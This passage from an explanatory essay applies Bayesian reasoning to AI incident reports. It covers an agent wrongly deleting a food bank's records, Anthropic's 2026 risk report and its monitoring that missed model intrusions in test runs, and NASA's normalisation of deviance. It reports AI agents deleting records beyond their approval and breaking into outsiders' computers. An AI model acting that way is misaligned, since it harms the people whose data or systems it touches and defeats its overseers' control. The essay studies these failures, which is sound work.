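The rewritten version is calmer but does not make the food bank look better. It includes two facts that the original summary left out. The agent could delete records without anyone's approval, and nobody has checked 25 of the earlier runs, which may contain more deletions.

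### One event, two conclusions

How much this incident should change someone's mind depends on the claim being judged. Suppose the developer has said the agent never deletes records it was supposed to keep. Customers give the agent 20 million tasks a year, and about one in ten wrongful deletions becomes public with complete logs. A reader sees the food bank's report and does not know how many others there are.

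The reader first wants to know about everyday risk, and thinks it equally likely that the agent wrongly deletes records in 1 task in a million or in 1 in 100,000. At the lower rate there would be 20 wrongful deletions a year, of which about two would become public, so the chance of at least one public case is 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent. At the higher rate there would be about 20 public cases, so at least one is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.16, meaning that at least one public case is 1.16 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower.

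The report is, however, strong evidence against the developer's claim that the agent never deletes the wrong records. If the claim is true, a report with complete logs could appear only because of a forgery or a serious mistake. Suppose the chance of that is 1 in 200 in a given year. If the agent does sometimes delete the wrong records, the chance of such a report is 86 per cent, even at the lower rate. The report is therefore about 170 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

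| Claim | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The higher everyday rate is correct | Complete logs | 1.16 | 50% | 54% |
| The agent sometimes deletes the wrong records | Complete logs | About 170 | 5% | 90% |
| The agent sometimes deletes the wrong records | Untraceable screenshot | 1.7 | 5% | 8% |

The last row uses an assumed 50 per cent chance that a convincing but false screenshot would appear even if the agent never made this mistake. Good documentation therefore matters a great deal for the developer's claim, but it does little to establish how often the agent makes the mistake in everyday use.

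The first result depends on what share of cases become public. If only 1 wrongful deletion in 1,000 became public, a public case would be unlikely at either rate, and the same report would favour the higher rate by about nine to one. Under the original assumption about publicity, finding no other report after a thorough search would strongly favour the lower rate, because the higher rate should have produced about 20.

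A shop that gives the agent 500 tasks a year faces a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent at the lower rate and 0.5 per cent at the higher rate. Its owner might reasonably keep a backup and continue using the agent. A hospital whose safety case relied on the developer's claim that the failure would "never" happen can no longer assume that, and should add a confirmation step before it gives the agent access to patient records.

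### How incidents changed a safety rating

Real incidents changed the conclusion of a formal safety argument in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to assess whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Two of the claims are that the models probably cannot do much in secret and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from any bad tendencies it does not yet know about. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of such a catastrophe from "very low" in February to "low".

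Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain. The Next Web quotes the stated reason for the change as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

An incident can weaken an argument without refuting any step in it. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if an argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it contains a serious mistake. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of the argument should put the overall risk at about 2 in 100,000. If a surprising incident reduces that confidence to 90 per cent, the estimate rises to about 11 in 100,000, even though nobody has found a mistake. This invented example illustrates why surprises matter so much when the estimated risk is tiny.

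Anthropic reasoned similarly after discovering that it had accidentally left safety filters off for contractors. It wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also raised its February rating for some chemical and biological risks from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) keeps this change separate from the one for misalignment.

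In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) agreed with the new rating but not with much of the argument for it. Thezvi objected that Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring to catch trouble, yet discovered the July intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search old test runs. This is a strong objection, although thezvi overstates it by writing that the models had open internet access in all 141,006 runs. Anthropic searched those runs because it believed the models could have obtained access. Thezvi also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on deliberate harm, when an agent can do great damage as a side effect of something else. Even if Anthropic ruled out the eight routes to catastrophe it imagined, there could be others.

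Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an especially informative incident. It also reported that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. A model is a poor judge of its own safety, as Mythos 5 acknowledged in the review, but its criticisms were specific and Anthropic accepted them as fair.

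Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the document, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. This agreement is reassuring about the document's reasoning, but it adds little evidence about incidents the document left out.

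An adjustment for general uncertainty is also not tied to a particular claim, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would justify reversing it or raising the rating again. Anthropic could fix this by listing which claims the incidents made less certain, and by how much.

The coverage also included an unsupported explanation of why Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, a more capable internal model it had mentioned. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) cites safety concerns. But in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company says it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release. Safety may have played a part, but that statement does not mention it.

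### When warnings become normal

An organisation can investigate every warning, follow its own rules and still convince itself that a fatal fault is acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this happened at NASA. The shuttle's designers had expected hot gas to leave the O-rings undamaged. Engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981, and investigated it.

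Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor repeated the same sequence for years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger and formally acknowledged that the risk might have increased. They reviewed the evidence, found reasons to think the joint would hold, and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each safe return became evidence in the next review, so NASA gradually came to accept deeper damage, gas leaking past the first ring, and finally damage to the second ring, which was supposed to be the backup. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

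The people involved had supporting data from tests, which had shown that a ring could seal with more damage than they had yet seen. The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they are now. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, and the worst cold-weather gas leak looked like the result of a freak cold spell. By 1985 damage was so common that another case no longer seemed notable. That summer NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction for flight after flight.

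Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, argued that limited damage does not show a margin of safety. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through, he said, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The designers never meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows that they misunderstood something.

Vaughan worked backwards from a disaster, but many organisations accept odd results for years without a disaster, so accepting an anomaly is not always a mistake. It is more defensible when engineers can explain the anomaly and decided beforehand how bad it would have to get before they stopped. NASA's engineers had only a partial explanation, and they raised their limit as the damage got worse.

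AI developers face the same temptation when a model approaches a limit they have set. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. By its August report, Anthropic had changed this to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web notes that Anthropic concedes its models may now significantly help some attackers, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, and thezvi thinks the scenario it describes is a reasonable one to focus on. But outsiders can't easily tell a better definition from a more convenient one, so thezvi thinks developers should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when a decision is pending.

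People can also come to accept smaller faults as normal. Staff who see agents bend minor rules every day may stop investigating such cases, and then overlook one that matters. One precaution is to record each accepted fault with the reason for accepting it, and to reconsider that decision when a different kind of fault appears. At NASA, for example, gas leaking past a shuttle booster's O-ring was a different problem from damage to the ring's surface.

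### Large numbers and extreme harm

When an incident rate is averaged over a very large number of uses, a new kind of failure can be hard to see. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a year and 1,000 serious incidents, or one per million. Its developer then adds a payment feature. In the first month, customers use the feature 20,000 times, and the chatbot sends money to the wrong person ten times. Those ten incidents raise the overall yearly rate only from 1.00 to 1.01 per million, which nobody would notice, even though the new feature fails once in every 2,000 uses.

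The same mistake is possible with Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four intrusions, or about 1 in 120 million. Exposure includes only use in which the failure could have occurred, and an agent without internet access cannot break into a stranger's computer. Anthropic found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and an address mentioned in a transcript does not prove that the model had a working connection. The rate among agents that could have reached an outsider must be much higher, but nobody has published the count needed to calculate it.

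Even with the right denominator, collecting enough data may take too long. Suppose AI agents control the chemical dosing at 100 waterworks, and one orders a dangerous dose, which a technician cancels. By the rule of three, the operators would need 30,000 plant-days, or 300 days at all 100 plants, without another such order to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per plant per day. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they could expect a dangerous order every ten days on average while they collected the data.

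The operators could instead require a technician to approve every change in dose for those 300 days. If this costs £1 million, and a poisoned water supply would do £500 million of damage, the precaution is worthwhile as long as they think it removes more than a 1 in 500 chance of disaster. They can justify it without concluding that the agents are dangerous, and they can drop it later if the agents do well.

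This reasoning can also be abused, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile if someone imagines a large enough disaster. The killer drone would have justified great expense, though it never existed. The operators therefore need to check that the dangerous order was real, which their logs should let them do in hours. Precautions can also cause harm. A city that bans robotaxis after one terrible crash sends their passengers back to human drivers, who seem to injure people more often.

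When investigators have confirmed an event and understand how it happened, they may not need to know how often such events occur. In 1974, a plane nearly hit a mountain in Virginia six weeks before an airliner crashed into it. The near miss was reason enough to warn every airline.
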